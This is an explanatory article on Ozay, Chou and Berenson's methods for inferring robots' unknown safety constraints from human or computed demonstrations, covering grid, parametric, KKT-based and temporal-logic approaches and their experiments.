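# Necmiye Ozay, Glen Chou and Dmitry Berenson on learning safety constraints from demonstrations

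## The problem of finding out which rules a demonstrator is following

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a branch of robotics in which a robot uses recordings of people doing a task safely to work out what they were avoiding. Suppose someone guides a robot arm from a cabinet to a table and takes a detour, although nothing visible blocks the straight line. If that person was trying to keep the motion short, the detour is evidence of a rule that put something along the straight line off limits. Necmiye Ozay, Glen Chou and Dmitry Berenson developed algorithms that make this inference, in a series of papers that began at the University of Michigan in 2018.

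The three approached the problem from different backgrounds. Berenson, on the University of Michigan faculty since 2016, works on learning and motion planning for manipulation, in which robot arms and hands must move among objects. Chou was a doctoral student at Michigan from 2017 to 2022, with Berenson and Ozay as joint advisers, and is now an assistant professor at Georgia Tech. Ozay is a control theorist. The University of Michigan, in *Necmiye Ozay receives IEEE CSS Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize* (2021), describes Ozay as an early proponent of correct-by-construction control of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches of mode.

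### Where a specification comes from

Engineers usually design a controller and then test it. In correct-by-construction control, an algorithm instead derives the controller from a written specification, which the controller provably meets under some assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, including Ozay, 2016) applies this method to the system that keeps a car at a set speed or at a safe distance from the car in front. The researchers took the requirements from an international standard and translated them into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. One requirement is that the time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed, must never fall below a minimum. Another is that the car must eventually maintain the speed the driver has chosen.

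The second requirement can be read in two ways. "Maintain" might mean never exceeding the chosen speed, or staying close to it, whether above or below. Nilsson and colleagues formalized both readings and got two different controllers, each provably correct for its own reading. The proofs don't establish which reading the driver would want. The researchers acknowledge this when they say that settling correctness in advance lets testing concentrate on the models and on whether the specification captured what people intended.

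A survey by Ghasemi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2023) describes models and specifications as the main building blocks of formal methods, and someone has to supply the specification. Ozay's *A Compositional Approach to Modular Cyber-Physical Control System Design* develops ways to split a complex specification into local ones for the parts of a system, so it also assumes that a specification exists. In industry, according to a seminar report from Dagstuhl, the German center for computer science meetings, requirements are typically summaries of discussions between developers and their customers, and roboticists do not always state formal specifications. There is a standard for cruise control, but none for a task like carrying a full glass past a seated guest.

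In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) propose learning a robot's constraints from what people do, because a user cannot practically program in every constraint the robot should obey across all its tasks. Other groups are still working on the wider problem of inferring a demonstrator's rules. For instance, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) infers a specification from demonstrations as a probabilistic automaton, a state machine with probabilities on its transitions.

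### Copying, inferring a reward, inferring a rule

Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot by example. In the simplest version, the robot copies the demonstrator by recording positions and velocities, then fitting a function that predicts the demonstrator's velocity at any position with a small average squared error. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) points out that the recordings are finite and capture safety only implicitly, so the fitted motion is not guaranteed to avoid obstacles, or to reach the goal if something knocks the robot off course.

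Inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ng and Russell, tries to recover the purpose of the demonstrator's motion. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as inferring the unknown reward function of an agent that behaves optimally in a Markov decision process, a model in which actions move the agent from state to state and earn rewards. Control engineers use a closely related method, inverse optimal control, which infers a cost to minimize rather than a reward to maximize. With either method, the robot can then optimize the inferred function in situations the demonstrator never faced.

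*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) warns that an agent may learn an unsafe policy even if every demonstration was safe. It proposes checking the policy against an explicit safety specification during learning. This works well only if someone has already written the specification.

Chou and colleagues give two reasons not to represent a rule as a penalty in the reward. First, a planner will break the rule and accept the penalty if doing so saves enough elsewhere, whereas an autonomous car must never collide. Second, a rule such as keeping away from the scene of an accident applies to many trips with different costs, but a learned penalty is hard to separate from the trip on which the robot learned it. If the learner treats the rule as another term in the cost, it is unclear whether a given swerve served to avoid the penalty or to improve the true cost. Chou and colleagues address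 this by assuming that the learner already knows the true cost, a considerable assumption on which much of their approach depends.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) shows the danger of penalties on a grid of three rows and eight columns. Every square of the middle row is forbidden except the leftmost. The demonstrator starts in the bottom row, directly below a goal in the top row, and goes around the left end of the forbidden squares, taking ten moves instead of two. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 12, so the detour scores 2 points. A learner could explain the detour by penalties on the forbidden squares, from 3 points at either end of the forbidden stretch to 9 below the goal. Every route through a forbidden square would then score at most 1 point, so the detour would be the best route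 and the penalties would fit the demonstration perfectly. But if the robot starts in the bottom right corner, going through the nearest forbidden square loses only 3 extra points and scores 4 in all, while the safe route takes thirteen moves and scores −1, so the robot goes through the forbidden square.

Large enough penalties would act as a prohibition, but the demonstration gives no reason to choose them. Raising the penalty on squares the demonstrator never entered leaves the detour optimal, so 9 points and 9,000 fit equally well. In a second example, Chou and colleagues gave the penalty learner the obstacle's true outline, so it had to find only the weight of the penalty. A weight of 0.15 reproduced both demonstrations but still produced paths through the obstacle from other starting points. Anyone who insists on an enormous weight has already assumed that the demonstrator is following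 a rule, and may as well write it as a hard constraint. That assumption can be wrong. Someone who walks around a lawn may only prefer to spare the grass and would cross it when late for a train, so a hard constraint learned from those walks would forbid too much.

### The demonstrator's problem and its inverse

Write ξ for a trajectory, the sequence of states x₁, x₂, … that the system passes through together with the control actions u₁, u₂, … that drive it. In the 2018 formulation, lightly simplified, the demonstrator solves this problem:

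> minimize c(ξ), the cost of the task at hand
>
> subject to ξ ∈ K, the known constraints that all tasks share
>
> and ξ ∈ K′, the known constraints of this task alone
>
> and φ(ξ) ∈ S, the unknown constraint that all tasks share

The set K contains the dynamics, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t), which determine where each action leads, and the limits on the controls. K′ contains the start and the goal. The function φ maps a trajectory into the constraint space, where the rule is expressed. It returns positions if the rule is to avoid an obstacle, and the orientation of the hand if the rule is to keep a cup from spilling. S is the safe set, and its complement, A, is the unsafe set. In the cases Chou and colleagues focus on, a trajectory breaks the rule if any of its states is in A.

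People rarely find the best trajectory, so the definition of a demonstration doesn't require it to be optimal. A demonstration must obey every constraint, and its cost can be at most (1 + δ) times the lowest possible cost, where δ is the suboptimality bound. If δ is 0.1, the cost can be up to 10 percent above the minimum.

Planning is the forward version of this problem, in which everything is known except ξ. The inverse problem is to find S from the demonstrations, their cost functions, K, K′ and φ. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes the constraints as known and looks for c, which is why Chou and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. The known constraints matter because a lower-cost path reveals a rule only if the demonstrator could have taken it. If the arm took a detour because it was too short to follow the straight line, the detour reflects the arm's length and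 not a rule.

No one can search every possible set S. One way to narrow the search is to divide the constraint space into cells and mark each as safe or unsafe. Another is to assume a parameterization, which is a form for the constraint with some numbers left open. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) write the safe set as all points p with g(p, θ) ≤ 0, where the observer knows the function g and must find θ. If the unsafe set is a box, θ lists the positions of its sides.

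### The KKT conditions in one variable

The 2018 algorithm looks for cheaper trajectories that the demonstrator passed up. The 2020 paper relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under standard regularity assumptions. For the problem of minimizing c(x) subject to a single constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0, they introduce an extra number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how hard the constraint pushes against the solution. There are four of them:

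- Feasibility: g(x, θ) ≤ 0. The solution obeys the constraint.
- Nonnegativity: λ ≥ 0. The constraint can push the solution only toward the safe side.
- Complementary slackness: λ · g(x, θ) = 0. A constraint that the solution does not touch exerts no push.
- Stationarity: c′(x) + λ · g′(x, θ) = 0, where the prime marks the derivative with respect to x. The pull of the cost and the push of the constraint cancel.

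Suppose a robot on a straight track is trying to reach position 3, but there is a barrier at some unknown position θ. The robot minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ θ, so g(x, θ) = x − θ, and the stationarity condition is 2(x − 3) + λ = 0. If an observer sees the robot stop at x = 1, then λ must be 4. Because λ is not zero, complementary slackness, 4 · (1 − θ) = 0, gives θ = 1, which means the robot is standing against the barrier. Comparing values of the objective leads to the same conclusion, since the objective is 4 at position 1 and only 1 at position 2, and the robot would have moved to position 2 if it could.

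Now suppose the robot stops at x = 3. Stationarity gives λ = 0, so complementary slackness holds for any θ. Only feasibility restricts θ, by requiring θ ≥ 3, so the barrier could be at 3 or anywhere beyond it.

The same equations show how much the inference depends on the assumed cost. If the robot stopped at x = 4, λ would have to be −2. Since λ cannot be negative, no barrier of this kind could explain the stop, and the observer would learn that some assumption was wrong. A worse error is one the observer cannot detect. Suppose the robot at x = 1 had wanted to be at 1 all along. Its true multiplier is then 0, and its position shows only that θ ≥ 1. But an observer who believes the target was 3 will calculate λ = 4 as before, find every condition satisfied, and conclude that there is a barrier at 1.

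### Why many constraints fit the same data

A demonstration determines a constraint only where the constraint limits the demonstrator's behavior. The robot that stopped at 3 never touched the barrier, so a range of constraints would explain the data equally well. Chou and colleagues keep all of these consistent constraints. A state is guaranteed safe if it is safe under every one of them, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every one. After the stop at 3, all positions up to 3 are guaranteed safe, none is guaranteed unsafe, and position 5 is undecided. After the stop at 1, only one constraint is left, so every position on the track is guaranteed either safe or unsafe. These classifications are correct as long as the true constraint is in the range, which it is if the observer has the right cost and the right form of constraint and the demonstrator reached a local optimum.

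The inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the constraint. Without the assumption that the constraint has the form x ≤ θ, the stop at 1 rules out only the positions the demonstrator would have preferred, those strictly between 1 and 5. Position 6 might be safe. If no form is assumed at all, a trivial answer is to forbid every state the demonstrator did not visit, which makes any demonstration the best one available.

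Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that a constant reward makes all behavior optimal, so it is consistent with anything a demonstrator does. The paper lists two more sources of ambiguity. Rescaling a reward can leave the behavior unchanged, and the same behavior may be optimal under two rewards that really differ. Unsafe sets can't be rescaled, since a state is either in the set or out of it, but two different unsafe sets can still explain the same behavior.

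More demonstrations help, but they can't always identify the exact forbidden region. Chou and colleagues tested a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region and a demonstrator who minimized path length. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations, together with the shorter paths they ruled out, reduced these to three. The three sets differ only in whether they include one of two particular squares, the other, or both. No further demonstration can distinguish them because, for any start and goal, every shorter path that crosses one of the two squares also crosses the other.

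## 2018 to 2019: Inferring unsafe regions from cheaper paths not taken

The 2018 algorithm assumes that demonstrations are optimal. Suppose another trajectory completes the same task as a demonstration at lower cost, while obeying the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal. That trajectory must break the unknown rule, because if it were safe, the demonstration would not be optimal. Each demonstration therefore yields examples of unsafe behavior without anyone having to act unsafely. Chou and colleagues generate these examples by computer and then look for an unsafe set that accounts for all of them.

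### Generating the cheaper trajectories

Finding a cheaper trajectory is itself a planning problem, and Chou and colleagues consider it the hardest part of the method. They use hit-and-run sampling, a way of drawing random points from a region with a complicated shape. The region here is the set of all trajectories that satisfy the known constraints and cost less than the demonstration. Each point in it is an entire trajectory, so a path of ten waypoints in the plane, for example, is one point in a 20-dimensional space.

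The sampler starts from the demonstration and picks a random direction. It finds how far it can go along that line, forward and backward, without leaving the region. Then it moves to a random point on that segment and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the region.

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid before control limits are applied, and a quadratic equation gives the ends of each stretch. The sampler enforces the control limits by discarding trajectories that violate them. For a nonlinear system, the line may cross the region in several separate pieces, so the sampler tries a point and, if it falls outside the region, narrows the search toward the current trajectory. This can be slow. Drawing 300,000 trajectories for a point robot near a U-shaped obstacle took 11.5 minutes on a 2017 laptop, while drawing 10,000 for a car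 with limited steering took two hours.

### Labeling the cells

The next step divides the constraint space into cells z₁, …, z_G and gives each cell a variable O(zᵢ), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

> for every demonstration, the sum of O(zᵢ) over the cells it visits = 0
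>
> for every sampled cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(zᵢ) over the cells it visits ≥ 1

Every solution is a consistent constraint. Listing them all is impractical on a large grid, so Chou and colleagues test each cell separately. They force a cell to be safe and use the solver to check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe.

A cheaper trajectory gives weak evidence when it is long, because any of its cells might be the unsafe one. Suppose a trajectory passes through seven cells of a 25-cell grid, and the start and goal are known to be safe. It rules out only the labelings that mark all five cells in between as safe, or one in 32. If four of the five were already known to be safe, the fifth would have to be unsafe, which would rule out half of all labelings of the remaining cells.

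The sampler can create this second situation by changing only a short piece of the demonstration. Suppose a robot that moves at most 1.5 units per step must get from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps. The demonstrator, who wants a short path, places the intermediate waypoint at (1, 1), which gives a path of length 2.83. Moving the waypoint to (1, 0.5) would shorten the path to 2.24. Both endpoints are known to be safe, so (1, 0.5) must be unsafe. The same reasoning works on a piece of a longer demonstration if lowering the cost of the piece always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. This is true when the cost is a sum over steps, as it is for path length.

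### Counting the possibilities on a five-by-five grid

The five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region shows how much the cheaper paths contribute. The robot can move to any of the eight neighboring squares, and the grid is small enough that Chou and colleagues could enumerate the shorter paths instead of sampling them. Out of 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, these numbers remain after each demonstration:

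| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and shorter paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The first row follows from counting visited squares. The first demonstration passes through seven squares, leaving 18 undecided and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of forbidden squares. After four demonstrations, 17 squares are known to be safe and eight are undecided, so 2⁸ = 256 sets remain. Without the shorter paths, one of these would be the empty set, in which no square is forbidden.

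The shorter paths determine whether six of the eight undecided squares are safe. Every shorter path crosses both of the other two squares or neither, so three possible unsafe sets remain: one with the first square, one with the second, and one with both.

### What the method can learn for certain

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the grid method can't identify all of a large unsafe set. Chou and colleagues prove that every state the method can show to be unsafe lies within Δx of the set's boundary, where Δx is the greatest distance the system can travel in one time step. The method can identify the unsafe state on a lower-cost trajectory only if all the other states on it are known to be safe. The previous state is then safe and at most Δx away, so the boundary is also at most Δx away. In continuous time, Δx shrinks to zero, so the method can show only states on the boundary to be unsafe.

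Often the method can't learn even the full shell. A demonstrator who minimizes path length and walks straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall, since no path is shorter than a straight one. Nothing can be learned from a demonstration, either, if the dynamics allow only one sequence of controls that gets from the start to the goal in the time allowed, because there is no other trajectory to compare it with.

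To ensure that the cells marked as guaranteed unsafe really are unsafe, the 2018 paper required the obstacle to be at least one step thick. But a thick obstacle can still share a cell with free space, and in the journal version Chou and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition on the grid. In discrete time, if no cell contains both safe and unsafe states, all the marked cells lie inside the true unsafe set. If some cells are mixed, the marked cells lie inside the true unsafe set enlarged by the radius of the smallest ball that can hold the largest cell.

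Continuous motion needs another condition. The computer records a trajectory only at certain moments, and at least one of them must fall in each cell the trajectory crosses. Otherwise a path might cross a forbidden cell between two recordings, and if all but one of the recorded cells are known to be safe, the program will wrongly mark the remaining one as unsafe. In that case, the padding must grow by the greatest distance between any two points on the same sampled piece.

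These conditions protect against marking safe cells as unsafe, but an unmarked cell may still be unsafe. The middle of a thick obstacle stays unmarked no matter how many demonstrations there are, so a planner that treated unmarked cells as free could drive into it. On a grid, the only cells guaranteed safe are those the demonstrators visited. Chou and colleagues can label the remaining cells by preferring solutions in which neighboring cells have the same label, and with eleven demonstrations this recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. But this preference is an assumption about the shape of obstacles, so the labels it adds aren't guaranteed to be correct.

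### A car, a human driver and a hillside

One experiment used the Dubins' car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius. The demonstrations minimized travel time around a polygonal obstacle. The smoothness preference brought the error close to zero, but the method also marked two blocks of cells outside the obstacle as guaranteed unsafe. Some sampled trajectories lost time passing through cells that no demonstration visited, then made it up by cutting across the obstacle. The recordings were too sparse for the method to locate the violation correctly.

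The result is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem would permit a false alarm almost anywhere on this map, because the padding in the journal version is 8.2 units and the map is only about 8 units across. Chou and colleagues regard the bound as very conservative and report that further demonstrations remove such false alarms in practice. When a demonstration passes through a wrongly marked cell, the algorithm discards the sampled trajectory that caused the mark.

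When a demonstration is not optimal, a trajectory with a slightly lower cost may also be safe. If the suboptimality bound δ is known, the method can treat a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In a driving simulator test where people steered around a box and between trees, Chou and colleagues used a graded version of this rule. If the human's path had cost c, they treated any trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe. From 0.9c to c, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell linearly from one to zero. The program then assigned each cell a probability of being unsafe instead of a yes or no.

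This test had the largest error of all the grid experiments, which Chou and colleagues attribute to mislabeled trajectories. The threshold of 0.9 rests on the assumption that the drivers' costs were never more than about 11 percent above the best possible. If someone had driven a path costing 20 percent more than the best safe path, the best safe path would have cost 0.83c, and the method would have labeled it unsafe with certainty.

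In another test, a mobile robot had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more, where it would slip. The learner had a map of the slope at every point. Chou and colleagues divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into cells 0.005 wide and recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly from one demonstration produced by a planning algorithm. All places with the same slope share a cell, so a detour around one hillside gives information about every other hillside. However, someone must already know that slope is what matters.

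### From cells to parameters

A grid becomes unmanageable as the constraint space gains dimensions. A constraint on the position and orientation of a robot's hand has six dimensions, and dividing each into ten would make a million cells. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) replace the grid with an assumed parameterization. If the constraint is a six-dimensional box, twelve numbers describe it, a lower and an upper limit for each dimension.

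The data impose much the same constraints as before. If the unsafe set is a box, every state on a demonstration must lie beyond at least one of the box's sides, and every cheaper trajectory must have at least one state within all of them. A mixed-integer program encodes these alternatives with variables that are either 0 or 1. When a variable is 1, the corresponding inequality must hold, and when it is 0, a very large constant loosens the inequality so that it has no effect.

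Assuming a shape for the unsafe set allows conclusions about places that no trajectory visited. Suppose the unsafe set is a single interval on a line, and that positions 2 and 6 are known to be safe from demonstrations, while 3 and 5 are known to be unsafe from lower-cost trajectories. Position 4 must then be unsafe, because any interval that contains 3 and 5 contains 4. Position 1 must be safe, because an interval that contains 1 and 3 would also contain 2. On a grid, both positions would remain undecided. The shell theorem therefore no longer limits what the method can learn, and the method can mark states deep inside an obstacle as unsafe if this follows from the assumed shape and the states near the boundary.

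To classify a state, the algorithm requires the state to be unsafe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the state is guaranteed safe. Requiring the state to be safe instead tests whether it is guaranteed unsafe. If both versions have solutions, the algorithm labels the state "unsure". A related program finds the largest cube around a state that shares its classification, which gives a planner whole regions to use or avoid.

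In discrete time, these answers are correct if the assumed form is right. With continuous motion, the states labeled guaranteed safe are still safe, but those labeled guaranteed unsafe may extend past the true boundary, as on the grid. In the journal version, Chou and colleagues repeated the U-shape experiment, assuming the obstacle was a union of three boxes, and recovered it exactly from six of the eleven earlier demonstrations.

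The number of boxes a rule requires is often unknown, so the 2019 algorithm starts with one and adds more until some arrangement fits the data. This gives the smallest number that explains the demonstrations so far. If the true number is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose there is a safe gap between two obstacles, and one point in each is known from the data to be unsafe. A single box that contains both points also covers part of the gap, so the algorithm would report safe ground as guaranteed unsafe. It can also make the more dangerous mistake of reporting unsafe states as guaranteed safe.

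Using too many boxes preserves the guarantee but leaves more states undecided. The user can't determine from the data alone how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may lie far from every demonstration. In the 2019 paper's U-shape experiment, for example, two boxes were enough to fit the data after the second demonstration, but some of the classifications were wrong. Fitting the third demonstration required another box, and the errors disappeared.

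### An arm, a quadrotor and a pushed block

The main test of the parametric method used a model of a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to carry a cup to a person without tilting it too far or coming too close. Chou and colleagues represented this rule as a box in the six dimensions of hand position and orientation. From seven computed demonstrations that kept the joints' movement short, the method recovered the safe set almost exactly, with no errors in the regions it marked as guaranteed safe or unsafe. Sampling took 12.5 minutes, and solving the program took about two seconds.

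They repeated the test with five demonstrations, which a person recorded by dragging the arm through a virtual reality scene. The algorithm used only trajectories whose cost was less than 0.9 times that of the human's. Some of these might still be safe, so it looked for the box that explained as many of them as possible. The result was less accurate. One of the three orientation angles could safely take any value, but after four demonstrations the method still marked part of its range as unsafe. The fifth demonstration happened to pass through the extremes of that range and removed most of the error. Chou and colleagues attribute the error to the conversion to discrete time steps and to not knowing exactly how suboptimal the person was.

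The quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, had a 12-dimensional state and had to fly around a known obstacle. The unknown rule was a limit on how fast it could rotate about three axes. Two computed demonstrations were enough to recover this limit exactly.

In the third test, a simulated arm pushed a block across a table, and the rule was that the block's center had to stay out of a rectangle. No equation for the block's motion was available, so the sampler tried sequences of controls in the simulator, which took two hours per demonstration. The arm had too little control over the block for the sampler to change only a short piece of the block's path, so each lower-cost trajectory showed only that the block's center had entered the rectangle at some point along the way. Assuming that the unsafe region was a rectangle made up for this missing detail. After two demonstrations, the learned regions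 closely matched the true ones, and none of the guaranteed classifications was wrong.

For comparison, Chou and colleagues trained neural networks on the same safe and unsafe trajectories. The networks were less accurate than the parametric method on the arm, and did even worse on the quadrotor and the block, where there were fewer informative samples. They came close to the parametric method on a diagonal obstacle that no finite number of upright boxes can represent exactly. The comparison somewhat favors the parametric method, because the networks were tested only on states which that method had classified as guaranteed safe or unsafe. The earlier grid method made no errors on the U-shape but classified much less of the space.

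Chou and colleagues used small numbers of demonstrations, but they chose ones that would be informative about the constraint. When they instead used 35 random pairs of start and goal on the U-shape, accuracy stayed about the same. The method identified more of the safe set, because the paths covered more ground, but less of the unsafe set, because many of the paths never came near the obstacle.

Both versions of the method compare a demonstration with the best trajectory anywhere. If someone always walks around the left side of a table because they never noticed that the right side is much shorter, the algorithm would infer that something on the right is forbidden. The journal version lists this among its limitations and suggests using the KKT conditions to learn from people who have found only a locally optimal route.

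## 2020: Learning from local optimality, and learning rules about order and time

In their January 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues assume only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would lower the cost. Their algorithm searches directly for constraint parameters θ under which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions. It therefore doesn't need to sample cheaper trajectories, and it doesn't require an exact cost function.

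At each state of a recorded trajectory, the known constraints, such as the dynamics and control limits, may be enough to satisfy the stationarity condition. If they aren't, the unknown constraint must also contribute, so the state must lie on its boundary.

When the unsafe set is a box, only a side that the state touches can constrain the trajectory, so the algorithm must also select that side. This makes the search a mixed-integer program, as in 2019. The algorithm also needs equations for the dynamics, because it uses their derivatives. It would therefore not work on the pushed block of 2019, whose motion came from a simulator.

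### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm classifies a state p with the same kind of query as in 2019, but the KKT conditions take the place of the sampled trajectories. To test whether p is guaranteed safe, it looks for a solution to this problem:

> find θ and the multipliers such that
>
> every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions
>
> and g(p, θ) > 0

If no solution exists, p is guaranteed safe. For the robot on the track that stopped at 1 on its way to 3, the KKT conditions give a barrier at θ = 1. Position 0 could be unsafe only if θ were below 0, so there is no solution and position 0 is guaranteed safe.

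These answers are provably correct. The demonstrations are locally optimal under the true parameter θ*, so they satisfy the KKT conditions with θ*, and θ* is one of the solutions. If p is safe under every solution, it is safe under θ*, so it really is safe. The same argument works for unsafe states.

The argument fails if θ* is not among the solutions. This can happen because the assumed parameterization can't express the true constraint, as when the 2019 method used too few boxes, or because the demonstrations are not quite locally optimal, as is usually the case when people give them. In that second case the conditions may have no solution, so Chou and colleagues look for the θ that violates stationarity and complementary slackness the least. The true θ may violate them more than some other value does, and the proof does not cover this version. A similar proof would need a link between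 how suboptimal a path is and how badly it violates the conditions, and no one knows that link in general.

The KKT method assumes only that demonstrations are locally optimal, so it can learn less from them than a method that assumes global optimality. In a two-dimensional test, the demonstrator took detours around a box. A wall of zero thickness touching the middle of each path would explain the detours just as well, because no small change could shorten a path without crossing the wall. The KKT method therefore could not mark any area as guaranteed unsafe. Assuming global optimality, the shorter trajectories through the box showed that part of its interior was unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove in general that, with unlimited data, assuming local optimality never reveals an unsafe state that assuming global optimality would miss. In practice, no sampler finds every trajectory that improves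 on a demonstration, and the KKT method learned more in their larger experiments.

### Allowing for an uncertain cost

The observer may know the form of the demonstrator's cost function but not its weights. In that case, Chou and colleagues add the weights as unknowns in the same program. A state is then guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every combination of weights and constraint that explains the demonstrations.

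How much this uncertainty matters depends on what behavior the possible costs could produce. Chou and colleagues tested two families of costs on a pair of demonstrations around a box. The first family had two weights, one on the squared horizontal movement at each step and one on the squared vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The second had 20 weights, each between 0.001 and 5, on the even powers of these movements from the 2nd power to the 20th.

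The method learned nothing about the box when the cost had two weights that could be negative, but recovered it exactly when the cost had 20 positive weights. Negative weights allow for a demonstrator who prefers a long path and would take a detour even with no obstacle present. The 20 positive weights all penalize movement, so whatever their values, something must have forced the detour. An observer can therefore be quite vague about the cost and still infer the obstacle, provided the direction of the demonstrator's preference is certain.

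### A bartender and a quadrotor

In the main test with human data, a simulated seven-joint arm had to carry drinks from a cabinet, or from another bartender, to a customer. It had to keep the glass upright, avoid the furniture, and stay out of a box around the customer, because sweeping movements there might seem aggressive. Fifteen numbers described these rules. A person recorded five demonstrations in virtual reality, and the program took 17.2 seconds to find all fifteen numbers.

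The recovered safe and unsafe sets matched the true ones, although the proof does not guarantee this for suboptimal demonstrations like these. The 2019 sampling method learned the limits on the hand's orientation fairly well but did not discover that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. Because the whole arm had to avoid the furniture, the program had to check 18 points along the arm for every sampled trajectory, which limited it to too few samples.

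A quadrotor test had 23 unknowns: the dimensions of two buildings and limits on tilt, rotation speed and control effort. From six computed demonstrations, the program found a solution in 19.4 seconds. It started with one box for the buildings and added a second when no single box could satisfy the KKT conditions. The program worked with cost weights that were uncertain by a factor of 300, while the sampling method received the exact cost. The two methods did about equally well on simple limits such as rotation speed, but the sampling method had trouble locating the buildings because, with so many unknown rules, it often couldn't identify which one a lower-cost trajectory had broken.

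A planner can extract safe volumes from the learned constraint in advance or query states while planning. Chou and colleagues tried the second approach with an arm moving a heavy object near glassware, where the hand had to stay outside an ellipse. Each query took 0.073 seconds, and planning two new motions took two and six minutes. On the bartender's larger problem, a single query took about 16 seconds, which is too slow for a planner that must check thousands of states.

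### Rules that depend on what happened before

A set of forbidden states can't express every rule. For example, a robot serving a drink may go to the customer only after it has filled the cup. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), Chou, Ozay and Berenson extend the approach to rules of this kind. Their 2021 paper, *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, adds full proofs and a test on a physical arm.

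Both papers use linear temporal logic (LTL). Its basic statements are called atomic propositions, and in these papers they have the form "the system is in region i". Formulas combine them with "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "not in region 2 until in region 1" requires the robot to visit region 1 before region 2. The learner may have to find both the shapes of the regions and the formula.

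Most earlier methods for learning such formulas needed examples of failure as well as success. Chou and colleagues point out that asking someone to drop a fragile object or crash a robot to collect data can be unsafe. They again get their negative examples by assuming that the demonstrator was trying to keep a cost low.

The program represents a formula as a graph. Each node is a proposition or an operator, and each operator points to the parts it applies to. "Eventually in region 1, and eventually in region 2" has five nodes. To check it against a demonstration, the program works out whether each node is true (1) or false (0) from each step onward. For a five-step path that is in region 1 at step 2 and in region 2 at step 4, the values are:

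| Node | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In region 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eventually in region 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eventually in region 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both "eventually" nodes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 at the start of the last row means that the whole path satisfies the formula. The connections between nodes and the shapes of the regions are unknowns in a mixed-integer program, and the KKT conditions relate those shapes to the path.

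### Proposing formulas and rejecting them

If a demonstration satisfies a formula, that is weak evidence that the demonstrator was following it. Every demonstration satisfies a formula that is always true, and "visit region 1 or region 2" fits any path that visits both. To narrow the choice, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a formula and regions that fit the demonstrations, then searches for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula, starts from the same place as a demonstration, obeys the known constraints, and has a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.

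If it finds one, the proposed formula must be wrong, because a demonstrator bound only by that formula would have done better. The algorithm keeps the trajectory as a counterexample, which every later proposal must rule out. It accepts a formula when it cannot find such a trajectory for any demonstration. The search begins with the smallest graphs and adds a node only when no formula of the current size works.

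Many proposals would fail this test for an obvious reason, so Chou and colleagues add a condition called spec-optimality to remove them in advance. The program picks one region and one moment of the demonstration and switches whether the robot counts as inside or outside the region, which is possible only if the robot was on the region's boundary at that moment. The demonstration is not spec-optimal under a formula if the switch would leave that formula satisfied and let the demonstrator lower the cost with a small adjustment.

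Suppose the five-step path makes a detour to each region. The program discards the formula "visit region 1 or region 2", because the robot could have skipped region 1, saved distance and still satisfied it. It keeps "visit both", because skipping either region would make that formula false. Stricter versions change several region-and-moment pairs together, which rules out more formulas before the loop starts but makes the program larger.

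Spec-optimality considers only small changes to the path, so it can miss rules about order. Someone who passes region 2, visits region 1, and then returns to region 2 could have taken a shorter route by visiting region 2 first. That route differs from the original path by more than a small change, so only the search for counterexamples will find it.

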